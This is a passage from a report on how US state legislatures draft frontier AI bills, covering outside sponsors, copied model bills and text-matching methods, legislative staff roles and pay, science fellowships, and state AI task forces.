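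Authors might also leave sponsors' names off bills that look likely to fail, which would make sponsored bills seem more successful than they are. Kroeger tested this by relabelling a random share of the failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored. The sponsored bills' advantage before matching fell from 44 points to 28 when 15 percent were relabelled, and disappeared only at 50 percent. Hidden sponsors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the test doesn't show whether sponsors choose bills that were already likely to pass.

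Kroeger also found that legislators introduced fewer sponsored bills as they gained experience. Assembly members introduced about three fewer in their third term than in their first. They also introduced about four fewer bills of their own, so the shift away from outside sponsors was modest.

### What legislators have to disclose

When KQED investigated in 2015, neither house required legislators to disclose a bill's sponsor or what the sponsor had done. Committee staff learned of sponsors from a form that bill authors filled in voluntarily. Each quarter, lobbyists had to list the bills they had worked on, but they did not have to say whether they had testified on a bill or written all of it.

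Legislators also disagree about what a sponsor is. In December 2014, Senator Jerry Hill met airline lobbyists and local government representatives to discuss changing how counties tax aircraft. Two people at the meeting told KQED that the airlines had drafted bill language. Hill's resulting bill, SB 661, listed no sponsor. Hill said he did not believe in sponsored bills, which he defined as bills that an interest group controls from start to finish, including which amendments are accepted. Wiener made the final decisions on SB 1047, so by Hill's definition that bill had no sponsor either.

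Other sponsors go unrecorded by accident. Lake Tahoe News reported that committee staff sometimes fail to flag a sponsor, and that legislators completely rewrite some bills in the last days of a session. But the custom of naming sponsors has sometimes been strong. In the late 1980s, undercover FBI agents investigating corruption wrote two California bills on behalf of fake companies, one called Gulf Shrimp Fisheries, and the bill analyses listed the companies as sponsors.

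After the Mercury News series, legislative leaders proposed rule changes and outside groups asked for mandatory disclosure of meetings between legislators and lobbyists, according to Goldsmith Awards' *Sponsored Bills in Sacramento*. Five years later, KQED still found no rule on sponsors. Separately, two legislators from different parties wrote bills to put lobbyists' position letters online, as at least ten other states do. The Legislature killed both bills, according to Tan's *Half a Billion in Lobbying, Zero Transparency*, an article on an investor's advocacy site.

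### The dispute over the Legislature's own lawyers

California's Legislative Counsel drafts bills for legislators, but lobbyists can get its help through a legislator's office. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* describes a practice little known outside Sacramento, in which a legislator's office requests an "unbacked" bill, a draft that no legislator has yet agreed to introduce. Staff and lobbyists told KQED that some of these requests come from lobbyists, and that the legislator may have little or no part in them. The lobbyist can then offer the finished draft to other members or hold it until late in the session.

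At the time, members could introduce 40 bills each in a two-year session, but they could request any number of unbacked ones. KQED asked Legislative Counsel and legislative leaders only for totals, not for the text of any draft. Legislative Counsel refused, citing exemptions in both of the state's open records laws, and would not confirm whether such records existed. The office's budget for legal services that year was $92.7 million, but the public cannot tell how much of its work was for lobbyists.

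A small nonprofit without a lawyer can get a competent draft through the service, and a well-drafted bill is better for everyone who has to obey it. However, KQED's sources said that powerful groups use the service too, sometimes ordering several versions of one proposal as a hedge. Jessica Levinson, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, argued that legislators who outsource their work should at least tell the public. Releasing the totals would have been a small concession because they would not have revealed any member's plans.

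### Copied bills across the country

Most other states have nothing like California's sponsor listings, so researchers compare the wording of bills instead. Reporters at USA Today and The Arizona Republic spent two years on one such comparison, published in 2019 in partnership with the Center for Public Integrity. Their software compared nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress with known model bills, which are ready-made texts that groups offer to legislators in several states. Over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

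That is only about 1 percent of the bills searched, but it is a minimum, because the software looked for nearly identical text and could compare bills only with models the reporters had found. Industry groups and conservative organisations had written most of the models. One of them, the Asbestos Transparency Act, made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue. It came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model bills together. The bill's author in Colorado, Jerry Sonnenberg, relied on "my experts" to explain it at a hearing, and later said he had not known that one of them worked for the US Chamber of Commerce.

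The reporters also interviewed more than 50 legislators who had sponsored copied bills. Half knew the text came from a model bill. Twenty either did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill, and five insisted it was their own work. Legislators' statements about who wrote a bill, including a frontier AI bill, are therefore weak evidence unless drafts support them.

Drafting offices do not always filter out copied text. The director of Pennsylvania's drafting office said the office often copies directly from model legislation, though the legislator decides whether to use the result. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's lawyers a model campus speech bill from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated".

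### How software finds shared text

Researchers use several methods to detect copying. To see how they differ, suppose one state's bill contains the sentence "A developer shall report each incident within 15 days", and another's contains "A developer shall report each incident within 72 hours".

The simplest method looks for identical strings of words. Each nine-word sentence contains five overlapping five-word strings. The three that begin with "a", "developer" and "shall" are the same in both sentences, but the other two differ because they include part of the deadline. If the researcher uses eight-word strings, the sentences share none. Short strings pick up stock legal phrases that nobody copied, while long ones miss copied text with small edits.

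Cosine similarity ignores word order and compares how often each word appears. If *A* and *B* are the word counts of the two texts, the score is:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Seven words appear once in each sentence, so the top of the fraction is 7. Each sentence has nine different words, so each square root is 3 and the bottom is 9. The score is 7/9, or about 0.78. A score of 1 means the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common.

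In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2018), the political scientists Jansa, Hansen and Gray used this measure after removing numbers, punctuation and common words. If the second deadline in the example had been 30 days instead of 72 hours, the two cleaned sentences would have scored a perfect 1. This is a drawback for comparing frontier AI laws, because much of the bargaining over them was about numbers such as deadlines, fines and revenue thresholds.

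Rewording is a bigger problem. "Companies must notify officials of accidents in two weeks" imposes nearly the same duty as the 15-day sentence, but shares no words with it and scores 0. Newer software can catch some of this by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) applied both approaches to states' advice for schools. It counted shared strings of five, eight and ten words, and sentences whose meanings were at least 80, 90 or 98 percent similar on the cosine scale. It found, for example, that West Virginia's and Utah's guidance shared wording with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. Researchers could use the same approach on bills.

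Text-matching software cannot detect ideas passed on in conversation or trace a deletion to whoever suggested it. For example, Anthropic's clearest influence on SB 1047 was the removal of the Frontier Model Division, which left no Anthropic wording in the bill to match. A match also doesn't show which text was copied from the other, or whether both came from a third, as the Utah and Nebraska bills probably did.

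### Does thin staffing lead to more copying?

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) tested whether legislators rely on outside text when they lack the time and staff to write their own. One Oregon legislator said his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was out of session. The theory is that a group like ALEC makes it easier to pass a bill by providing text, research and witnesses, mostly to legislators who already agree with it.

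Hertel-Fernandez combined a leaked 1995 ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 laws based on the group's model bills, with a survey of state legislators. California and New York were among the states where the most ALEC bills were introduced, with 41 and 37, but neither was among the five states that enacted the most. Virginia enacted the most, with 21. Across 49 states, less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, lower-paid members and fewer staff, enacted more ALEC bills. The difference between the least and most professional legislatures was about 11 laws in the most conservative state but only three in the most liberal one, and the smaller difference could have been due to chance.

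The pattern also appeared among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership posts took about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more. Hertel-Fernandez used these posts as a measure of resources because committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise. But leaders also have more seniority and political influence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staffing. The data covered one year and one organisation, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledged that this evidence couldn't establish what legislators would have done with more help.

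Other work suggests the opposite. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, an article on the London School of Economics' website, reports that Kroeger used a different text-matching method and found that legislators with more experience and resources introduced more ALEC bills. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the high introduction counts in California and New York are consistent with both sets of results.

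Jansa and colleagues studied copying between states using nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, such as letting parents leave newborns safely at hospitals. Each law's score was its cosine similarity to the most similar earlier law, on a scale of 0 to 100. Because a state can copy another state's law only if it adopts the policy, they used a two-stage model to estimate first the chance of adoption and then the amount of copying.

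The model predicted that a law in California, the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower on text similarity than one in New Hampshire, the least professional. A second index of professionalism gave a gap of 14 points. For comparison, Indiana's safe haven law scored 71 against the Texas law it resembled, even though Indiana had changed the age limit and protected the identity of the person leaving the child. Among the components of professionalism, higher staff spending was most closely linked to original text, with a gap of about 26 points between the lowest- and highest-spending states. That link was no longer statistically significant in a model with less restrictive assumptions, and the researchers called it "suggestive rather than conclusive".

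The result most relevant to AI bills comes from a later study of 18 policies, Hansen and Jansa's *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (2021). Legislatures with more resources again rewrote more text on average, but on complex policies, those with few resources rewrote about as much as the others. Frontier AI is a complex subject, so small staffs may not lead to much more copying there. Text matching doesn't identify who did the rewriting, however, so Utah would be counted as rewriting the Nebraska bill whether Fiefia's staff or an advocacy group did the work.

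In 1990 California's voters passed Proposition 140, which limited spending on legislators' pay, staff and expenses to 80 percent of the previous year's level or $950,000 per member, whichever was lower (Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins 2004). Kroeger, Garlick and Pellaton (2024) studied the measure in *Legislative capacity limits interest group influence*. A sudden cut is closer to an experiment, and so better evidence, than a comparison between states, which differ in many ways. But the measure also imposed term limits, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing experienced members.

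Together, these studies make it likely that thin staffing increases word-for-word copying, at least on simpler subjects. Good staffing doesn't stop legislators from using outside text, since 40 percent of bills in well-staffed California had outside sponsors. But a larger staff can change the text after it arrives, as the Assembly's consultants did with SB 1047.

### Studies of AI bills

Research on AI bills has so far concentrated on which ones pass. Denford, Dawson and colleagues examined 386 state bills as they stood on October 20, 2025, in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Brookings Institution, 2026). Bills on responsible governance had the highest passage rate, with 39 percent (44 of 114) becoming law. The rate for bills on transparency and trust, the theme closest to the frontier AI laws, was 15.5 percent.

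The researchers then looked at six state characteristics, including income, workforce skills, the business environment and party control, to find which combinations went with each outcome. States with few technical workers or a weak business environment tended not to pass AI bills. Denford and colleagues suggest that legislators there have fewer local experts to consult, and that in other states companies help to improve bills. This is plausible, but they had no data on legislative staff, expert advice or who drafted the bills. They also counted pending bills as not passed, so some apparent failures may just have needed more time.

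A narrower review, *AI Watermarking* (2026), covered 43 measures on labelling AI-generated content, 32 of them from 18 states. Six of the state measures became law. Most of the rejected bills failed because the session ended. Neither study counted outside sponsors, so nobody can yet say whether AI bills depend on outside text more than other bills do.

### Expertise and organised interests

Defenders of outside drafting say that legislators cannot be experts in everything. Ken Cooley, a California Assembly member, told KQED that he had not written his bill on carbon allowances, which came from a manufacturers' group, and that he was "certainly not an energy expert". Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, said in the USA Today investigation that "this is how all laws are written". Outside text also comes from groups other than industry. The Sacramento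 Bee reported that the most common sponsors in California were labor unions and liberal public interest groups.

Critics reply that outside text may not suit the state that adopts it. Jansa and colleagues recount that Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute; legislators had copied the error from an ALEC model. In *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (Vock 2022), Jansa says that copying cuts short the political process in which people with different views spot problems and adapt the language. Agencies then find the law harder to carry out, and fewer people feel committed to making it work. Illinois's SB 3312 contains a stray mention of California, a small example of the same carelessness.

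A more basic objection is that some groups can afford to offer more help than others. Hertel-Fernandez found no group on the left that matched ALEC's scale, so legislators who needed ready-made bills got more of them from business. In *Ghostwriting Legislation* (2026), Kroeger argues that democracy may suffer if elected officials must depend substantially on outsiders for good bills. The book also reports a survey experiment in which the public disapproved of outside drafting.

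The evidence that organised interests dominate is mixed. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (Callaghan, Karch and Kroeger, 2022) compared more than 2,400 state bills challenging national policies with over 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to develop the text internally or take it from another state than to use a model. However, the other state may have taken its text from an interest group. Illinois, for example, reused clauses that SB 53's sponsors had probably helped to write. Spending does not guarantee success. The League of California Cities spent over $2 million on lobbying but got its way on only 55 percent of bills, which placed it 71st in a ranking by CalMatters. Low-cost methods can also help. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen and Struthers, 2024) found that California climate bills did better in committee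 when smaller groups sent letters of support.

These studies measure how often outside text gets into bills and which legislators use it. They cannot settle whether the expertise is worth the influence that comes with it, because none measures whether the resulting laws work better. Researchers could start by comparing how often legislatures correct laws with and without outside sponsors, or how often courts strike them down. For frontier AI there are only three laws to compare, and the oldest took effect in January 2026.

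## Working on AI bills as legislative staff

Four kinds of staff work on the text of a technical bill inside a legislature: legislators' aides, committee consultants, drafting lawyers and central analysts. Employers in California, New York and Utah have advertised versions of these jobs since 2023, and none asked for training in computer science. They mostly wanted people who could write well, negotiate and navigate the legislative process.

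### The legislator's aide

Legislative aides handle the daily work on a bill. The California State Senate's *Legislative Aide* (2026), a posting for Senator Durazo's office, lists "taking primary responsibility for several" of the senator's bills as the first duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, advertised a similar job in the California State Assembly's *Legislative Assistant* (2026). The assistant would research policy, write fact sheets and talking points, meet interested groups and advise her on particular subjects. She preferred applicants with one or two years' experience in the Legislature.

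A legislative director supervises the assistants and plans the member's bills with the chief of staff. Another Assembly member, Leticia Castillo, wanted candidates for that job to have four years' experience or at least one outstanding year as a senior assistant, according to the California State Assembly's *Legislative Director* (2026).

Aides can't accept or refuse a change to an AI bill on their own authority. But they usually choose which outside experts to call, which requests to explain to the bill's author in detail, and what to recommend.

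In New York the job can involve much more publicity work. Senator Kristen Gonzalez chaired the Internet and Technology committee when it amended the RAISE Act. A job posting from her office, the New York State Senate's *Policy Director* (2026), lists op-eds, rallies and press conferences alongside helping to write bills and meeting advocates.

A Utah legislator has less help of this kind. The Utah Senate's *Senate Legislative Assistant* (2026) describes an assistant who works for several senators at once, mostly on scheduling and letters, with some "miscellaneous research". Interns answer email and look things up during the seven-week session, for a stipend of $4,150. A Utah legislator who receives a redline of their frontier AI bill probably has to read it personally or pass it to the central staff.

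Legislators hire their own aides. Applicants for the California jobs emailed a résumé and cover letter to the member's office. Gonzalez limited each document to one page and also asked for three references.

### The committee consultant

Consultants for the California State Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of SB 1047. A year earlier, the committee had advertised for another consultant. The Assembly's listing, *Associate, Senior, or Principal Consultant* (2023), sought someone "experienced in multiparty negotiations" who enjoyed writing and was interested in new questions about technology. The California State Senate's *Consultant*, a listing for the equivalent Senate committee, required three years' relevant experience and knowledge of the committee's subjects, including AI, and the duties included negotiating bill language. The Senate committee has only a chief consultant, an assistant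 consultant and an assistant.

Some committees want lawyers. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee advertised for an attorney and listed technology law among several backgrounds it preferred but did not require (California State Assembly, *Consultant*, 2026).

Of the four jobs, this one probably gives the most influence over a bill's wording, because authors need the chair's support. Consultants also manage the chair's own bills in the committee's field, so a consultant may be negotiating an AI bill for the chair while writing the supposedly neutral analysis of another member's bill.

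### The drafting lawyer

Lawyers in California's drafting office often have a dozen or more measures open at once, and sometimes more than 100 in the weeks before the February deadline for new bills. Micheli's *Practical tips for working with Office of Legislative Counsel* attributes these figures to former members of the office. The lawyers have to treat every draft as if it will become law, even when the bill's author expects to rewrite it later. At least one manager and a proofreader check each draft.

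Drafting lawyers can propose several ways to write a duty, but the lobbyist Micheli advises staff not to rely on them "to solve a policy problem". On an AI bill, a lawyer can notice that a sentence has two meanings but is less likely to know which one matches how companies train models. Micheli also suggests bringing the drafting lawyer into long negotiations, so that the final text reflects what the parties meant (*Suggestions to Legislators, Staff, and Lobbyists on Bill and Amendment Drafting*, 2026).

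California's office hires through the civil service, and its lawyers can be promoted by examination after at least six years of practice. The New York State Legislative Bill Drafting Commission hires outside the civil service rules. According to its *Assistant Counsel* (2025), junior lawyers must belong to the state bar and be available on weeknights and weekends. As they gain experience, the commission assigns them to particular legislators. They also work on the governor's program bills.

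Utah's legislature had more than 20 lawyers for its 104 members, according to the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *Nonpartisan Legislative Associate General Counsel* (2024). That is about one lawyer for every five members, compared with two for every three in California. Utah's legislative lawyers also staff committees and represent the Legislature in court.

### The central analyst

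New York has no close equivalent of California's committee consultants, so central staff who answer to the leaders of each house do much of that work. Analysts in the Assembly's Program and Counsel office report to the speaker, help committee chairs set their priorities, and brief members on bills. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative Analyst* (2025) required a bachelor's degree for the job. Lawyers in the same office draft bills, write the accompanying memoranda, and find out what lobbyists think, according to the New York State Assembly's *Associate Counsel*. A bill's author, such as Bores, therefore depends partly on staff who work for the speaker, whose support the bill needs.

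In Utah, a central policy analyst does some of the work that an aide would do in Sacramento. According to the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *Legislative Policy Analyst* (2026), the analyst identifies bill requests that are too vague to draft, offers the bill's author options and fills in the details before a lawyer writes the text. The analyst must stay neutral and talks to agencies and lobbyists only at the author's direction. Applicants need a master's degree and go through a timed writing test and two rounds of interviews, a more formal process than legislators use to hire their own aides.

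Other central staff are openly partisan. The Utah House of Representatives' *House Majority Senior Policy Advisor* (2026) required at least five years' experience for a job that includes running the "lifting and sifting" of bills, the process of deciding which remaining bills get priority at the end of the session. An adviser can therefore affect whether a bill passes without working on its wording.

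### What the jobs pay

The table converts advertised pay to yearly amounts, assuming a 40-hour week in Utah.

| Job | California | New York | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator's aide or director | $65,000–$124,000 | $75,000–$95,000 (director) | $58,000–$62,000 (shared assistant) |
| Committee consultant | $47,000–$219,000 | Central staff do most of this work | Central staff do this work |
| Drafting lawyer | $145,000–$193,000 (experienced) | No official figure in the posting | $127,000–$191,000 |
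| Central analyst | Committee consultants do much of this work | $55,000–$65,000 | $92,000–$176,000 |

The California figure for lawyers is approximate because it comes from the California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Attorney IV*, a 2025 posting for workplace investigators in the same office, who are on the state's general pay scale for attorneys. The wide range for consultants covers three grades, and few new hires start near the top. The California State Assembly's *Chief Consultant* (2026) gives a pay scale for the agriculture committee's top job that reaches $277,000 a year, but the committee expected to pay between $126,000 and $186,000.

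New York's pay is low for such a large legislature. In the New York State Senate's *Associate Counsel* (2026), the Senate majority offered $75,000 for a lawyer to advise members and help them negotiate. Utah's drafting lawyers start at least $50,000 higher. Utah's policy analysts typically start near the bottom of their pay scale, which is still well above the top of New York's range. Utah has few staff per legislator but pays its central specialists well, which a staff count doesn't show.

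### An amendment request through one week

The example week below uses an invented bill, company and advocacy group. The bill covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The committee needs the author's final amendments by noon on Friday.

On Monday the author's aide receives two redlines of that sentence. An AI company wants to count only a model's first training run. The bill's outside sponsor wants to count all of a model's training, because developers often train a model further after the first run. Each calls its change a clarification. The aide is responsible for about a dozen bills, and two of the others have the same deadline.

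On Tuesday the aide tests both versions on made-up models. A large lab uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 4 × 10^25 in later training, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Only the sponsor's version covers this lab. Then the aide imagines a startup that takes a free model, which another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and adds 10^22 of its own, one twenty-thousandth as much. The sponsor's version would make the startup a frontier developer.

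A university researcher tells the aide that both examples are plausible. The aide calls the sponsor, who had not meant to cover the startup. The aide then writes a third version, which counts all the training that the developer does itself. The lab's total is still 1.2 × 10^26, so the bill covers the lab but not the startup, whose total is only 10^22.

On Wednesday the aide sends the request to the drafting lawyer, with a sentence on its purpose, both redlines and the two examples. Micheli advises aides to pass on whatever a lobbyist has given them but not to let the lobbyist take over, because the lobbyist "represents a client, not the legislator". The aide doesn't label the proposed wording "negotiated language", since nobody has agreed to it yet and the lawyer may be able to improve it. That afternoon the lawyer calls back to point out that a company could divide the training between two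 subsidiaries and keep each one under the limit. The lawyer suggests adding the developer's affiliates.

The new draft arrives on Thursday. The aide checks it against the two examples again and shows it to the committee's consultant, who wants "affiliate" to mean the same thing as in the chair's own AI bill. Then the aide gets ten minutes with the author between hearings. The one-page briefing covers what each side asked for, how the draft treats the two models, who will object and what the aide recommends. The author agrees but wants the company to hear about it before the text is public.

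On Friday morning the author's office delivers the amendment, and the aide calls both groups. The company still opposes the bill. The public sees one changed sentence under the author's name, with no sign that two outside groups raised the question, an aide chose the rule, and a lawyer closed the loophole.

### Workload and turnover

The most direct evidence on how much time aides have for such work comes from Oregon, where an informal *Staff Survey* (2025) went to year-round staff of both parties in both chambers that April. Thirty-one people replied, a response rate of 34 percent if each of the 90 legislators' offices has one year-round employee.

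The survey asked which activities staff neglected or could not do between sessions. Policy writing was the most common answer, chosen by 18 of the 31 respondents, followed by outreach and reviewing agencies' rules with 15 each. But 26 respondents said their offices did policy writing between sessions, so the usual problem seems to be too little time for it. One respondent thought a second permanent assistant would lead to better-developed bills, with fewer placeholders and amendments. Another explained that offices prepare most of their bills from September, but get money for extra staff only once the formal session starts.

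These results need some caution because the sample is small and self-selected, and the survey's organisers used it to ask for a larger staff budget. Two respondents saw little need for another year-round assistant, and one of them called it a wasteful use of public money. The survey did not ask about AI. Still, if other states are similar, an advocacy group that offers a finished draft in the autumn is helping with the task that aides most often neglect.

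Several people described the effects of staff turnover, though the survey does not give a turnover rate. One wrote that offices train an assistant and then "immediately lose them again after a few months". Another called knowledge of a policy area "use it or lose it". An aide who has learned how developers measure training compute may have left by the time the bill's author needs to amend the law.

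Committees in better-staffed legislatures lose people too. Jith Meganathan was chief consultant to California's Assembly privacy committee in January 2023, and Josh Tosney, who worked on SB 1047, has the job now. John Bennett, who prepared the committee's analyses of SB 53 in 2025, is no longer on its staff list.

The hours also vary with the legislative calendar. The official week in the New York State Senate is 35 hours, but its *Policy Analyst* posting (2026) warns applicants of "extensive nights and weekends" during the session.

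### Changing jobs and the rules on lobbying

People who work on AI bills take what they know about the text to their next jobs. Slater Sharp helped prepare the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047, probably while he was a science fellow there. He later moved to Bauer-Kahan's personal office and then returned to the committee as a senior consultant. She announced his return at a hearing in March 2026, according to a CalMatters transcript. Nathan Calvin also kept working on Wiener's bills when he moved from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Encode AI, a different outside sponsor.

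New York and California have different rules on legislative staff leaving to lobby. For two years after they leave, New York's Public Officers Law bars former legislative employees from taking pay to lobby either house directly on bills. They can still advise a client who does the lobbying, for example by drafting an AI company's proposed changes to a bill. California's Political Reform Act bars former legislators from paid lobbying of the Legislature for a year, but the ban does not cover their staff, so a staff consultant could amend a frontier AI bill one month and lobby the same committee for an AI company the next.

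### Working for the legislature or for an outside sponsor

Legislative staff usually see more of a bill's history than an outside sponsor's employees do. The author's aide can read every redline, hear the author's private doubts and talk to the drafting lawyer in confidence. An advocate sees only what the author chooses to share, but can follow the same idea across several states. The Secure AI Project worked on bills in at least five states, while most aides work for one member of one legislature.

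Neither legislative staff nor advocates are fully independent. Aides have to pursue the bill author's goals, and nonpartisan staff in Utah must help with bills they may disagree with. Advocates can choose an employer whose aims they share, and their group can refuse to support a weakened bill, but they still have to follow the group's strategy and keep its donors willing to fund the group.

It is easier to get public credit for work on AI bills outside the legislature than as an aide. Aides' names rarely appear on a bill, although California's committee consultants sign their analyses. At a Senate committee hearing on October 21, 2026, the Secure AI Project submitted a paper, "How California Can Meet The Moment On Frontier AI Safety," under its own name. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Hearings* (2026) page lists that paper and also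 lists the committee's background paper, without an author.

Advocates can also speak more freely than legislative staff. Drafting lawyers have to keep their clients' confidences, and an aide who publicly explained why a bill's author gave up a clause could damage the next negotiation. For example, Encode AI's Sunny Gandhi answered questions about SB 53's whistleblower clause that Wiener's senior aides did not.

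Because of this difference, the most detailed accounts of how SB 1047 was written come from its author and from Calvin, an advocate. The aides who compared the drafts and instructed the lawyers have left no similar account, so public descriptions of these bills probably give them too little credit for the text.

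## How legislatures add technical expertise of their own

Legislative staff who handle AI bills are seldom hired for their technical knowledge. An aide who wants to know whether an outside draft is sound can turn to a visiting scientist, a state task force, a network shared with other states, or a chatbot. The help must come quickly to be of much use, because the aide may have only a few days to respond to a redline.

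### Science fellowships

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit founded in 1988 at the Legislature's request, started the first state science fellowship in 2009. According to CCST's job posting, it recruits 15 scientists and engineers with PhDs each year, trains them for a month, and places them as staff in the Assembly, the Senate, a state agency or the governor's offices.

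At first, interviewers questioned applicants closely about their research, and some of the scientists they picked struggled to settle in the Capitol. Alberts et al. (2025), who include several of the fellowship's founders and former leaders, report that the selection committee now judges leadership potential, communication, commitment, ability to benefit from the year, and scientific ability, in that order. Fellows also have to cover subjects outside their own fields. A legislative committee may therefore get a marine biologist to read its AI bills, though a scientist from another field can still check whether a paper supports a lobbyist's claim.

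In a survey after the fellowship's first decade, 89 percent of 67 former fellows said they had corrected a technical misunderstanding and their office had changed course as a result. Fifty-six percent said this happened weekly or monthly. The fellows were judging their own usefulness, so the figures are probably too high, and they don't show how many of the misunderstandings came from outside drafts. Sam Blakeslee, a state senator, said fellows could tell when lobbyists were misusing poor science.

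The best example on a frontier AI bill is Slater Sharp, who was probably still a science fellow when he helped the Assembly's privacy committee close the copying loophole in SB 1047. A fellow in a committee office can give an outside draft the scrutiny a legislature needs.

The program's weakness is that fellows leave after a year. The current fellowship runs from November 2, 2026 to October 31, 2027, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *CCST Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (2026). A fellow can follow a bill from its introduction to the governor's desk, but will be gone when the bill's author later seeks to amend the law. Some stay on in other jobs, as Sharp did, and about 36 percent of former fellows worked in California's state government in 2024.

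The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation helped start the fellowship with a matching grant of $3.5 million over five years. Between 2019 and 2023, the state contributed $31.5 million, and CCST reached its goal of a $30 million endowment, which pays for up to ten fellows a year. If the endowment paid out 4 percent a year, it would provide $1.2 million, or $120,000 for each of ten fellows. CCST relies mainly on philanthropic donors to fund the other five to seven fellows.

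An endowment protects fellows from pressure better than yearly gifts do, because a donor cannot threaten to withdraw money already given. Alberts et al. also recommend raising money from corporations, but an AI company that paid for the fellow reading an AI bill would have a conflict of interest. Alberts et al. describe no case in which a donor influenced a fellow, and CCST designed the selection process to keep special interests out.

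CCST's Legislative Academy on AI, which trains existing staff, was to begin with seminars and site visits in autumn 2025 and become a full yearly programme in 2026. Its main partner is Omidyar Network, one of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies. Omidyar Network's *Launching the Legislative Academy on AI to support California policymakers* (2025) lists topics including the basics of AI, algorithmic bias, effects on jobs, and data privacy. Omidyar's philanthropies have also funded Encode, so the same donor has supported both a group that brings bills to the Capitol and a course for the staff who examine them. The topics are broad and nothing suggests that the money slanted them, but a sceptical legislator could fairly ask to see the teaching materials.

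Virginia's COVES fellowship, which began in 2020, is much shorter, placing young scientists for 12 weeks in the summer (JCOTS, 2026). The legislature holds its regular session in winter, so the fellows miss the weeks when members negotiate over bills. Their placements do overlap with meetings of JCOTS, the legislature's commission on technology and science, which had at least eight bills to study in 2026. Summer is a good time to study a draft closely.

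Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, proposes that more states use endowments or private money to bring AI researchers into government. Its main example is a 2023 California law that ordered an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies. Officials polled the agencies with two emails and reported that there were none, although the unemployment agency was using an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud. NCSL (2026) asks Congress for money and technical expertise to help states enforce AI laws. These proposals would mostly help the officials who carry out laws, and only some of the new experts would reach the offices that write them. They also depend on money that states rarely have to spare. CCST got its endowment partly because California had a one-time budget surplus.

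### AI task forces

Rowell (2026), in *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies*, reviewed 16 measures from 13 states and territories for the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation. Each measure would have created a task force, council or similar body to study AI. Most of the bodies would have lasted 12 to 24 months, and the longest four years. They could have made recommendations but not made or enforced rules.

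Kansas Health Institute (2026) lists four of the measures as enacted by mid-February 2026, six as pending and six as failed. Alaska's was still pending 11 days after its task force was supposed to expire. The table shows the four that became law.

| Place | Members | End date | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | 11 voting members, including a senator as chair, agency officials and two people from private business | Two years after the first meeting, unless extended | Progress reports and a proposed framework for regulation |
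| Maryland | Four legislators, two officials, and appointees from business, health care, education, academia, and civil rights and consumer groups | June 2029 | Yearly reports |
| Mississippi | Two legislators and five executive officials, plus non-voting advisers | December 2027 | Yearly reports and tentative drafts of changes to state law |
| West Virginia | Agency officials and industry representatives, with two non-voting legislators | Last report due July 2027 | Yearly reports |

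Few of the study bodies had many technical experts. Alaska's would have consisted only of seven legislators. Kentucky's failed resolution was more promising because it would have reserved four of 15 seats for people from university AI and engineering programmes. The Kansas Health Institute's list of study topics does not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm, and several of the bodies would mainly have examined how state agencies use AI.

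Interest groups compete for the seats. In March 2025, nine public interest groups wrote to a Maryland Senate committee to oppose the bill creating that state's group. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, objected that the bill gave seats to the real estate, e-commerce and biotechnology industries but none to labor, civil rights, consumer or privacy groups. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection* (2025) gives a similar account. The enacted version has seats for civil rights and consumer groups and for an academic with AI expertise, but none for labor. The critics seem to have got most of what they wanted, though the letter may not have been the only reason.

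A task force is useful early on, when it can agree on definitions and hear the arguments that lobbyists will later bring to individual offices. The expert group behind SB 53 helped in this way, although the governor had appointed it. Even a well-chosen task force, however, can't review a redline that arrives on Monday and needs an answer by Friday. Mississippi's task force comes closest to giving legislators their own source of text, since it can draft changes to the state code. But executive officials hold five of its seven votes, so the text would still come largely from outside the legislature.

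Connecticut has linked its AI working group to the General Law Committee, which handles bills. The group's co-chairs, James Maroney and Roland Lemar, both sit on the committee, and one purpose of the group's first meeting was to inform the committee's direction, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). In Kansas, a bill for a statutory task force died in committee in 2026, but legislators, officials, academics and companies were already meeting in an informal, non-voting group. At a hearing, members questioned whether that group was open and representative enough to be credible.

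### Services and networks shared between states

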